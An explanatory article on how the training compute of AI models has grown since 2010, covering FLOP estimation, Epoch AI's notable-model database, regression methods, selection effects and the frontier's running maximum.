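# Training compute growth at the frontier and in the typical notable AI model

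## Training compute, notable models and how growth is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, a program repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. Training compute therefore rises with both model size and the amount of data. Since about 2010, when researchers began to train deep neural networks on graphics chips, the compute used to train prominent models has grown several-fold a year.

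Researchers track training compute partly because they can measure it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* argued that better algorithms and data also drive AI progress but are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because it thought this was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, increases in scale account for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

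Published estimates of the growth rate run from about 2x to more than 11x a year. OpenAI found that compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or 11.5x a year. Epoch AI estimated 4.1x a year for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, 5.3x for models among the ten largest at release, and 9.5x for notable language models since June 2017. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, the figure was 10.9x. At the low end, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that compute for models far above the trend of their time doubled about every 10 months from late 2015 to early 2022, or 2.3x a year.

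Most of that spread comes from which models each analyst counted, and some of it from different periods and revised estimates. Over five years, growth of 2.3x a year multiplies compute by 64, while growth of 11.5x a year multiplies it by 200,000. The choice of models also affects whether compute appears to be growing faster for the largest models than for the typical notable one, or at a similar rate for both.

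### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second.) AlexNet, the University of Toronto image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's table of notable models. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020, about 660,000 times as much, and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 2023. The largest entry in the table is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5.0 × 10²⁶, about a billion times AlexNet's total. Newer models probably took even more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

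Few developers publish training compute totals, so analysts usually estimate them from either the model's design or the hardware used. OpenAI did both for AlexNet. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the pass itself, which triples the total. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, bringing the estimate to about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The hardware estimate uses the two graphics chips that trained the network for five to six days, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak, and assuming these ran at a third of it gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

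For the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the first route shrinks to a rule of thumb that Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out:

compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the data, and the examples are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter, multiplied by three, as in the AlexNet case. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

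The compute totals cover the final training run and leave out the experiments and failed attempts before it, which papers often do not report. The total for a model built on an earlier one includes the earlier model's compute, so Flan-PaLM, a further-trained version of Google's PaLM, appears in the table with the same 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP as PaLM. An operation on low-precision numbers counts the same as one on high-precision numbers, although it requires fewer computing resources.

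The estimates vary widely in quality. Epoch AI grades each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90% confidence ranges of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 either way. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, its range runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For some undisclosed models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, using the compute of other models that scored as well. Errors of this size matter much more when a single model sets the record than in a trend through hundreds of models. They do limited harm to such a trend unless the estimates tend to be too high in early years and too low later, or the reverse.

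### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Analysts report the same growth in three units. The growth factor, g, is the number by which compute multiplies in a year. The doubling time, T, is the number of months in which compute doubles. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, and a growth rate in OOM a year is the number of tenfold increases, or the fraction of one, that fits into a year. The conversions are:

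g = 2^(12/T)

T = 12 × log 2 / log g

OOM a year = log₁₀ g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 as a doubling time of 5.2 months, a factor of 5 a year, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. These figures are equivalent. A doubling time of 5.2 months means 12/5.2 = 2.3 doublings a year, which multiplies compute by 2^2.3, or about 5, and the base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.7.

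| Growth factor | Doubling time | OOM a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | 10.0 months | 0.36 | 64x |
| 4.1x | 5.9 months | 0.61 | 1,200x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,100x |
| 9.5x | 3.7 months | 0.98 | 77,000x |
| 11.5x | 3.4 months | 1.06 | 200,000x |

Sevilla and colleagues rounded their slopes to one decimal place in OOM a year, so a slope of 0.7 could stand for any growth factor from 4.5x to 5.6x a year. The doubling times they gave beside the slopes are safer to convert. For all their models since 2010, the doubling time was 5.6 months, or 4.4x a year, while a slope of 0.7 would suggest 5x.

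### The database and its notable models

Nearly all the evidence since 2022 comes from successive versions of one database. Sevilla and colleagues started it with 123 "milestone" systems, and Epoch AI had expanded it to 3,545 models by June 2026. Epoch AI marks some of these models as notable. A model needs to meet only one of the basic criteria in the *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from 2023 and early 2024: an improvement on the best previous result on a recognised benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, or significant use. *Inclusion*, the documentation as of June 2026, raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and defines significant use as more than a million monthly users. It also admits any model that cost more than $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. These revisions could shift the median notable model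 even if developers did nothing differently.

Notable models therefore don't have to be large. A robotics model from a few university laboratories can qualify by beating the previous best result on its own benchmark, which puts it in the same list as GPT-4. The trends include only notable models with both a publication date and a training compute estimate. Epoch AI's current analysis has 428 such models since 2010. The median notable model of a period is the one in the middle when the models with compute estimates are ranked by training compute.

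### Fitting a line to the logarithm of compute

Calculating a growth rate from just two models is simple but unreliable, because the result depends entirely on which two are chosen. Training compute rose from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for GPT-1 in June 2018 to 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in February 2019, which is growth of more than 700x a year. The same calculation for GPT-3 and GPT-4 gives 4.5x a year.

Analysts instead use a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithms of many models' compute:

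log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its publication date in years, and a and b are the values that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the slope b is the growth rate in OOM a year, and the annual growth factor is 10 to the power b. A model's vertical distance from the line is its residual. Residuals in this field are large. In Epoch AI's fit to the 428 notable models, publication date accounts for 60% of the variance in log compute, and the rest is scatter among models of similar age.

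A least-squares line tracks the average of log compute at each date, which is very different from the average of compute itself because the models are so scattered. The eight models in the table from May 2024 range from Octo-Base, a robotics model at 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, to GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their ordinary average is 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4o alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, within a few percent of the median.

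The average of the logs matches the median in that month because the models are spread about equally far above and below the middle on the logarithmic scale. A match is guaranteed only when the spread is symmetric, and often it is not. July 2023 has seven models, with a median of 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. One of them, the audio model AudioLM, used only 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which pulls the average of the logs down to the equivalent of 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a seventh of the median. Sevilla and colleagues removed such low outliers before fitting, defining them as models more than two standard deviations below the average of their contemporaries.

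The lopsidedness doesn't affect growth rates as long as it stays the same from year to year, because the average and the median then rise in parallel. If small specialist models become more or less common in the database, the average and the median can grow at different rates, and the slope of the fitted line is then no longer the growth rate of the median model. Median regression, which minimises absolute rather than squared distances, would follow the median directly, but the published trends for notable models use ordinary least squares.

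The ranges given with most growth factors usually come from bootstrapping. The analyst randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. After this is done about a thousand times, the middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% confidence interval. The interval shows how much the slope depends on which models happened to be in the sample, but it does not cover the choice of what kind of model to count. Epoch AI's interval for notable language models is 7.4x to 12.2x a year, while the one for the models far above trend in the 2022 data is 1.6x to 3.0x, so chance variation within the samples cannot explain the difference between the two growth rates.

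### The compute gap

The compute gap is frontier compute divided by the compute of the median notable model. If frontier compute F multiplies by f each year and the median M multiplies by m, then the gap G = F/M changes as follows over t years:

G(t) = G(0) × (f/m)^t

The gap grows each year by a factor of f/m, where f is the frontier's annual growth factor and m is the median's. With f = 5 and m = 4, it would grow by 25% a year and double in about three years. Small differences in growth rates compound, so it matters that f and m cover the same period and come from the same version of the data.

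If training compute grows by the same factor each year for the frontier and the median model, the ratio between them stays constant, but the difference in FLOP grows. For example, if the frontier starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and the median at 10²³, and both grow 4.5x a year, the difference rises from 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.0 × 10²⁶ in two years, about twenty times as much. The frontier model still uses 100 times the compute of the median one, and the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic chart. Because this case could be described as either a widening gap or no change, "widening" here always refers to the ratio.

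A ratio is also convertible into time. If the frontier and the median grow by the same factor g, the median trails the frontier by

lag in years = log G / log g

If compute grows 4.5x a year, a 100-fold gap corresponds to log 100 / log 4.5 = 2/0.65, or about three years. Today's median notable model would then have the compute that the frontier had three years ago, and the median would take three more years to reach the frontier's current level. These two periods differ when the frontier and the median grow at different rates. The time since the frontier was at the median's current level depends on the frontier's growth factor, and with f = 5 a 100-fold gap is 2.9 years. The time until the median reaches the frontier's current level depends on the median's growth factor, and with m = 4 it is 3.3 years. The lag can also lengthen while the ratio stays constant. If growth everywhere slowed from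 4.5x to 2x a year, the lag for a constant 100-fold gap would increase from three years to more than six and a half.

Measuring growth at the frontier requires a rule for deciding which models belong to it. A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels a model "large-scale" if it used at least 10²³ FLOP, a level that only two models in the table had passed before GPT-3 in May 2020. By October 2023, even Skywork-13B, a language model of modest size, had passed it. The published growth rates use four other ways of choosing models. The broadest fits one line through every notable model. The second keeps only record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier model. Together they trace the running maximum, which is the largest training compute of any model published up to a given date. The residual method keeps models whose log compute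 is more than a set distance above the average for their date. The top-N method keeps models that were among the N largest published so far when they came out, with N most often set at ten.

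## The trend across all notable models

Since 2022, published fits to all notable models have put growth in training compute since 2010 at between 4.1x and 4.7x a year. They all use versions of the same database, so their agreement is little evidence that its selection of models is good.

### Estimates since 2022

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 98 models from 2010 to early 2022. Training compute on that trend rose from about 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, doubling every 5.6 months, or growing 4.4x a year. To get an interval, they resampled the models and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates. Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 removed seven models and increased the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

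Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 estimates and found that training compute had grown 4.1x a year. For models since February 2022, where the earlier data ended, it found growth of 4.4x a year and concluded that the trend had held. But the interval for those two years runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, so the data are also consistent with a sharp slowdown or a near tripling of the growth rate. For models in the same database up to June 2020, growth was only 3.2x a year.

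| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 2010 to early 2022 | 4.4x | 3.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
| 2024 | 333 | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x (90%) |
| 2024 | not given | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 2.7x to 3.8x (90%) |
| 2024 | not given | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x (90%) |
| Current, results table | 428 | since 2010 | 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x (90%) |
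| Current, headline | not given | since 2010 | 4.4x | not given |

The last two rows come from the same page. Epoch AI gives 4.4x in the headline of its current analysis and 4.7x in the results table, without explaining the difference. The 4.7x figure probably comes from an older version of the data. The text beside the results table describes a database of over 2,700 models, but Epoch AI counted more than 3,000 by September 2025, when its main database page already showed the 4.4x figure. The models listed under the headline also run to September 2025 and number about 440, not 428. A least-squares fit to that list gives growth of 4.4x a year, which matches the headline.

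Epoch AI must have lowered the rate from 4.7x to 4.4x by adding, removing or re-estimating older models, because the models from 2024 and 2025 lie above the trend line on average and make it steeper. Edits to the database alone can therefore change the published rate by 0.3x.

The figure also stops in September 2025. Epoch AI's dashboard from November 2026 has a growth rate for frontier language models but none for notable models as a whole. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index report, charts the training compute of Epoch AI's notable models as of February 2026, but describes the increase only as "several orders of magnitude". The overview gives a figure of 3.3x a year since 2022 for "the computing power behind these models", but this is the growth in the total capacity of the world's AI chips, not in the compute of a training run.

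### How far models lie from the line

Individual models often fall far from the trend line. Epoch AI tested its 2024 fit by cross-validation. It fitted the line to nine-tenths of the models, measured how far the remaining tenth fell from it, and repeated this until every model had been held out once. The errors were measured in orders of magnitude, and their mean square was 3.27. A typical error is the square root of that, about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 64. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly one model in three used either more than 64 times the compute on the line or less than a 64th of it.

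The fit counts all notable models equally, however much compute they took to train. For example, PeptideBERT, a protein model from Carnegie Mellon University, came out on 28 August 2023 and took 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, came out nine days later and took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 80 million times as much.

Errors in the compute estimates account for little of the scatter around the trend. An estimate graded "likely" has a 90% range of a factor of ten either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The variance is therefore 0.37, about a ninth of the mean squared error. Most of the scatter reflects real differences in compute, because people train notable models for very different purposes and with very different budgets.

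With so much scatter, an interval as narrow as 4.3x to 5.2x may seem surprising. The standard error of the slope is approximately

SE = s / (d × √n)

where s is the scatter around the line, d is the standard deviation of the publication dates and n is the number of models. With s at 1.8 OOM, d at about 3.5 years and n at 428, the standard error is 0.025 OOM a year. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard errors each way, or about 0.04 OOM, which is a factor of 1.1. Dividing and multiplying 4.7x by 1.1 gives 4.3x and 5.2x, as in the results table.

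The same formula explains why the estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 was so imprecise. Over 27 months, the publication dates have a standard deviation of only about eight months, so the standard error is five times as large, even before accounting for the smaller number of models. A fit to all notable models can estimate growth over 15 years to within about 10%, but detecting a change in that growth takes many years of data.

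### Tests for a change in the growth rate

In 2024, Epoch AI checked whether another shape fit the data better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It tried a line with a kink, where growth switches from one constant rate to another; a line with a jump, where the level can also shift at the break; and a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate keeps rising.

Shapes with more parameters always fit at least as well, so Epoch AI compared them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises each extra parameter. A lower BIC is better. Epoch AI also computed the cross-validation error and counted how often each shape beat the straight line in random resamples of the data.

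| Shape | BIC | Mean squared error | Resamples in which it beat the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1351.9 | 3.27 | |
| Kink | 1358.1 | 3.27 | 42% |
| Jump | 1361.3 | 3.28 | 46% |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 3.24 | 24% |

The straight line has the best BIC and the hyperbolic curve has the smallest prediction error, though by only 1%. None of the alternatives won in more than half of the resamples. A separate chi-squared test favoured the kink and the jump, with p-values of about 0.01. But these p-values overstate the evidence, because the procedure had already searched for the best-fitting break date.

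Estimates of when growth changed are no more certain. The best estimate was December 2018, with a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers most of the period. Growth after the change was estimated at 5.6x a year, with an interval from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The upper end is so high because in some resamples the change falls near the end of the data, leaving only a handful of models to determine the slope.

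Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. With this much scatter, even a large one would be hard to see. If growth rose from 4x to 6x a year, compute would grow by an extra 0.18 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. After five years, models would be 0.9 OOM above the old trend, which is half the typical distance between a single model and the trend line.

Earlier analyses differed on whether growth was slowing or speeding up. When Sevilla and colleagues split their data at 2016, growth was 4.8x a year before and 3.5x after, with overlapping intervals. Two years later, the larger database gave 3.2x a year up to June 2020 and 4.1x for the whole period, which implies that later models used more compute than the early trend would predict. The only clear change came around 2010. Across the 19 models from 1952 to 2009, compute doubled only every 21 months, growing 1.5x a year.

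Epoch AI's newer list appears to give stronger evidence of a change in growth after 2010, but most of the apparent acceleration comes from a sudden rise in 2024, when the mix of models in the list also changed. The fitted trend in training compute is about 3x a year for models up to June 2020 and about 7x a year for later ones, a difference that scatter alone would rarely produce. From mid-2020 to the end of 2023, however, compute grew only about 3.4x a year, close to the earlier rate.

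### A changing mix of models

Of the 53 models on the list from 2010 to 2015, 33 are vision models and 13 are language models. All ten models from 2010 and 2011 came from universities or research institutes, and some of them only recognised handwritten digits.

Language models were common by 2017, but most were small. Of the 27 in the list from 2017 and 2018, 15 were trained with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, about twice what AlexNet had used in 2012. Many were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and set records on small collections of text. Biology models began to appear around the same time, starting with SPIDER2, a 2016 protein model trained with 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

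By contrast, 66 of the 76 models from January 2024 to September 2025 process language, often alongside images or sound. The developers have changed too. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies produced 87 on their own and academia produced one.

In the 2022 data, compute grew mostly because models within each field used more of it, rather than because the mix of fields changed. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted each field separately, compute grew 4x a year in vision, 5.7x in language and 3.4x in a group of smaller fields, compared with 4.4x for all models together. Only models that play games showed no consistent trend.

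Since then, the smallest models have almost vanished from the list. The table counts those that took less than 10²¹ FLOP.

| Year | Models in the list | Below 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 62 | 18 |
| 2022 | 59 | 17 |
| 2023 | 64 | 12 |
| 2024 | 54 | 2 |
| 2025 (to September) | 22 | 0 |

Some of this decline is ordinary growth, since any fixed level of compute becomes rarer as the field scales up, but the drop between 2023 and 2024 is abrupt. The average of log compute rose by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of 60, compared with a factor of about four in a typical year. Without models below 10²¹ FLOP in either year, the rise is 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 15, so about a third of the increase came from the disappearance of the smallest models. The rest includes real scaling, as many companies trained models at around GPT-4's level in 2024.

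Small models are missing partly because of how models qualify. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a small model may not qualify until it has enough citations or users, while the largest models usually qualify at once because of their cost and, often, their benchmark results. Data entry adds to the delay, as Epoch AI says that prominent releases usually enter the database within days but less prominent ones can take months. Some small models from 2024 and 2025 will therefore probably be added later and lower the recent end of the line.

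The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the most recent models. Counting only models through the end of 2023, training compute has grown about 3.8x a year since 2010. Adding the 76 later models, about a sixth of the total, raises the estimate to 4.4x a year.

A single large training run can also be counted more than once, because a model's compute total includes the compute used to train the model it was built on. Google's PaLM accounts for four entries in 2022: the original, the mathematics model Minerva, and the further-trained versions U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Similarly, the trend for all notable models counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, as two models. When Epoch AI projected how many models would pass various compute thresholds, it counted distinct training runs to avoid this, so it treated the two as one model.

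### The cost criterion

Citations, benchmark records and user numbers are only loosely related to compute. Development cost is much more closely related, because a training run costs roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation. That price is broadly similar for models trained at about the same time, so a rule that selects expensive models mostly selects those with the most compute.

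Epoch AI seems to have introduced this rule in mid-2024. Its older guide, whose edit history ends in February 2024, has four criteria and no mention of cost. Its analysis of models up to May 2024 uses the same four. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* included high training costs among the reasons for calling a model notable. The new rule most likely dates from 19 June, when, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the organisation restructured its documentation for the launch of a new data page, although the rule itself does not appear in the changelog.

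In November 2026, Epoch AI's database page was still partly out of date. It gave two definitions of a notable model, only one of which included a cost of over a million dollars as a criterion, and it listed the old citation threshold of 1,000 rather than the new one of 5,000. Like the cost criterion, the higher threshold shifts the set of notable models toward expensive ones, because it is harder for a cheap academic model to qualify through citations.

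The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI, so the cost threshold for notability is 1% of the record cost rather than $1 million, and it rises with each new record. At similar prices per operation, any model trained with at least 1% of the record compute qualifies automatically. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain AI, a language model from March 2024 that took 10²⁵ FLOP, would meet this test at release, before anyone had cited or used it. A model with a thousandth of that compute would have to qualify in some other way.

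Some models qualify for the sample because of their cost. If the biggest companies scale up, the minimum cost to qualify rises, and so does the compute of the models that qualify this way. The selection rule therefore links part of the sample to the largest models. It is unclear how much this has affected the measured trend, because many expensive models would also have qualified through a benchmark result or wide use.

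### Growth without scaling

A change in the mix can produce a growth trend by itself. Suppose that there are only two kinds of notable model, specialist models that take 10²¹ FLOP and large language models that take 10²⁴, and that neither kind ever grows. If language models make up 40% of the list at first, the average of log compute is

0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 24 = 22.2

If their share reaches 80% four years later, the average is

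0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 24 = 23.4

In this example, the average has risen by 1.2 OOM in four years, which is 0.3 OOM or 2x a year, although no developer has used more compute than before. The median changes more abruptly. It stays at 10²¹ FLOP while most models are specialist models, then rises a thousandfold as soon as language models pass half. In the real data, both kinds of model have grown and their sizes overlap, so the effect is smoother. But it is in the same direction, and it is stronger because the compute of notable language models has grown faster than that of other notable models.

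Sevilla and colleagues noted that adding small, less-cited models to the database evenly across all years would lower the trend line without changing its slope, but adding them mainly to some years would change the slope. In 2022 they worried about early papers, since obscure models from past decades are harder to find than recent ones. The newer list instead underrepresents small models from recent years, which have not yet had time to qualify, and this makes growth look faster.

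### The centre of a curated list

The trend line describes the typical model among those that Epoch AI considers notable and has a compute estimate for. Growth of four to five times a year since 2010 is well supported for these models, because the estimate holds with three times as many models, different starting dates and different ways of calculating the interval. The evidence for any shorter period is weaker, especially for the years since 2023.

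The trend line does not describe the typical AI model. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. It classed 156 of them as notable and had specific compute estimates for 84 of those, so only about a quarter of the 324 could enter the trend. The list of notable models probably captures a much lower share of smaller models, because few of them meet any of the notability criteria and many are never documented publicly.

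The selection also favours large models within each family. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI usually records the one that used the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, and less complete for earlier years and for specialised fields such as audio generation.

The typical AI model must therefore fall well below the line, but the list cannot show how far below or whether that distance is changing. Even the number of notable models depends on when the count is made. For 2025, the AI Index chapter gives 50 from the United States and 30 from China, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 and 35.

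## Record-setting models and the running maximum

Record-setting models define the frontier through the running maximum:

M(t) = the largest Cᵢ among all models with tᵢ ≤ t

Here Cᵢ is the training compute of model i and tᵢ is its publication date. On a chart, the running maximum stays level between records and jumps at each new one. Fewer than 30 of the roughly 440 notable models since 2010 in Epoch AI's current list set a record.

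Defining the frontier by the running maximum requires no threshold or comparison group, and small models can't affect it. It also directly addresses how large the largest training run will be at a future date, which is useful to lawmakers. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) points out that both the EU AI Act and the US executive order on AI then in force tied reporting requirements to compute thresholds. The running maximum gives the date when the first model passes each threshold.

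Sevilla and colleagues thought the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention, since they are the most likely to advance the frontier. But they warned against fitting trends to record-setting models, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result. Two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, dominated most of the published fits.

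### From rapid doubling to an apparent stall

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez began this line of research with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found a doubling time of 3.4 months. It covers 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in late 2017. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute, so not all of them set records. For example, DQN, a DeepMind program that played Atari games, used 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2013, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total.

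Still, the result was widely understood to be about records. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) described it as growth in the largest experiment of each year. The first and last data points alone give almost the same growth rate. Compute rose 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 12x a year, or a doubling every 3.3 months.

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, so OpenAI thought the growth could continue for several more years.

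Three years later, Lyzhov (2021) argued in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov added estimates for seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. GPT-3, which took the most compute of the seven, used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. That was less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years.

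According to Lyzhov, returning to the trend would have taken a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The shortfall is much larger if the trend line starts at AlphaGo Zero itself. Twelve doublings in the 42 months from October 2017 to April 2021 would bring the largest run to about 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. Grok 4, released four years later, used half that amount.

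Much of the discussion under Lyzhov's post concerned AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have put growth roughly on trend. Lyzhov calculated 2 × 10²³, and a commenter corrected this to 6 × 10²² because Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, so the choice between them could change the conclusion about whether the trend had continued or stopped. Epoch AI's table now lists 1.1 × 10²³.

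### Later fits to records and near-records

Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to the record-setting models in their data, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017.

| Records | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 10 | 19.9 | 14.4 to 30.4 | 1.5x |
| 2009 to 2016 | 7 | 7.2 | 3.1 to 11.9 | 3.2x |
| 2016 to 2022, with both AlphaGo models | 7 | 8.5 | 2.3 to 19.3 | 2.7x |
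| 2016 to 2022, without them | 9 | 7.5 | 6.1 to (misprint) | 3.0x |

The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year with the AlphaGo models included, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table's row labels appear to be correct, because the paper's chart of records leaves out the two AlphaGo models and shows 26 others, which equals 10 + 7 + 9. In the last row, the upper limit is printed as 7.1 months, which can't be right because the median is 7.6.

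Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from the 2022 data increases the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because four other models then qualify. AlphaGo Zero had the most training compute of any model until August 2021, which kept later models from setting records. With the two removed, the fitted line explains 93% of the variance instead of 66%. Growth is then nearly the same before and after 2016, so these records show no sign of a slowdown.

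However, neither rate includes a jump of several hundredfold in the running maximum. The trend line for 2009 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the next one starts at 10²¹ or higher, depending on whether it includes the AlphaGo models. Sevilla and colleagues treated this jump as a break in the trend around September 2015.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used a looser rule, keeping every model with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Including near-records provides more data and reduces the influence of any single model. Epoch AI later described the rule as requiring models to be within 10% of the record, which would be far stricter. After GPT-4, a model needed 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to meet Lohn's rule but would have needed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to come within 10% of the record.

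Lohn found that a line with a kink fitted much better than a straight one, with growth slowing after about 2017. The kinked line's BIC was better by 32 points, and a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence. Lohn thought diminishing returns were probably discouraging larger models, and noted that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

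The lengthening gaps between records are weak evidence of a slowdown, because compute still grew 4.5x a year over the 1,000 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Lohn's statistical result is stronger evidence, but the data almost certainly included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero at their old compute estimates. Lohn downloaded the data in November 2023, and in April 2024 Rahman and colleagues still described the two as the first models above 10²³ FLOP. Two very large models just before a kink in the trend make growth look faster before the kink and slower after it, as Epoch AI also found for the ten largest models.

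### AlphaGo Zero's two totals

Lyzhov's comparison implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies at least 1.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's figure, and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. Other estimates from the period have barely changed. For example, OpenAI estimated 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the image classifier Xception, and Epoch AI lists 4.4 × 10²⁰.

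Epoch AI's changelog does not mention the revision, but the likely reason is a change in which operations it counts. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. It ran its neural network many times before each move to look ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network on positions from the finished games. In 2024, Epoch AI wrote that most of the compute for the two AlphaGo models went into simulating games. Epoch AI now prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware time, and the formula in its current documentation covers only the passes over training examples.

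The numbers in DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero support this explanation. DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 board positions each time, for a total of 6.35 billion examples. One pass through the network takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, and training triples that:

6.35 × 10⁹ × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ = 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is exactly the figure in the current table. The program also played 29 million games against itself, running the network about 1,600 times per move. At roughly 200 moves a game, playing took

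29 × 10⁶ × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

which is close to the older totals. Generating the games therefore took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them, and the current figure almost certainly leaves it out.

Both counts are valid for different purposes. The lower one is more comparable with the total for a language model that learns from existing text, because that total also excludes the compute that produced the text. The higher one better reflects how much a developer was willing to spend on a single system, so it is more useful for predicting the largest run that anyone will pay for. Sevilla and colleagues cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

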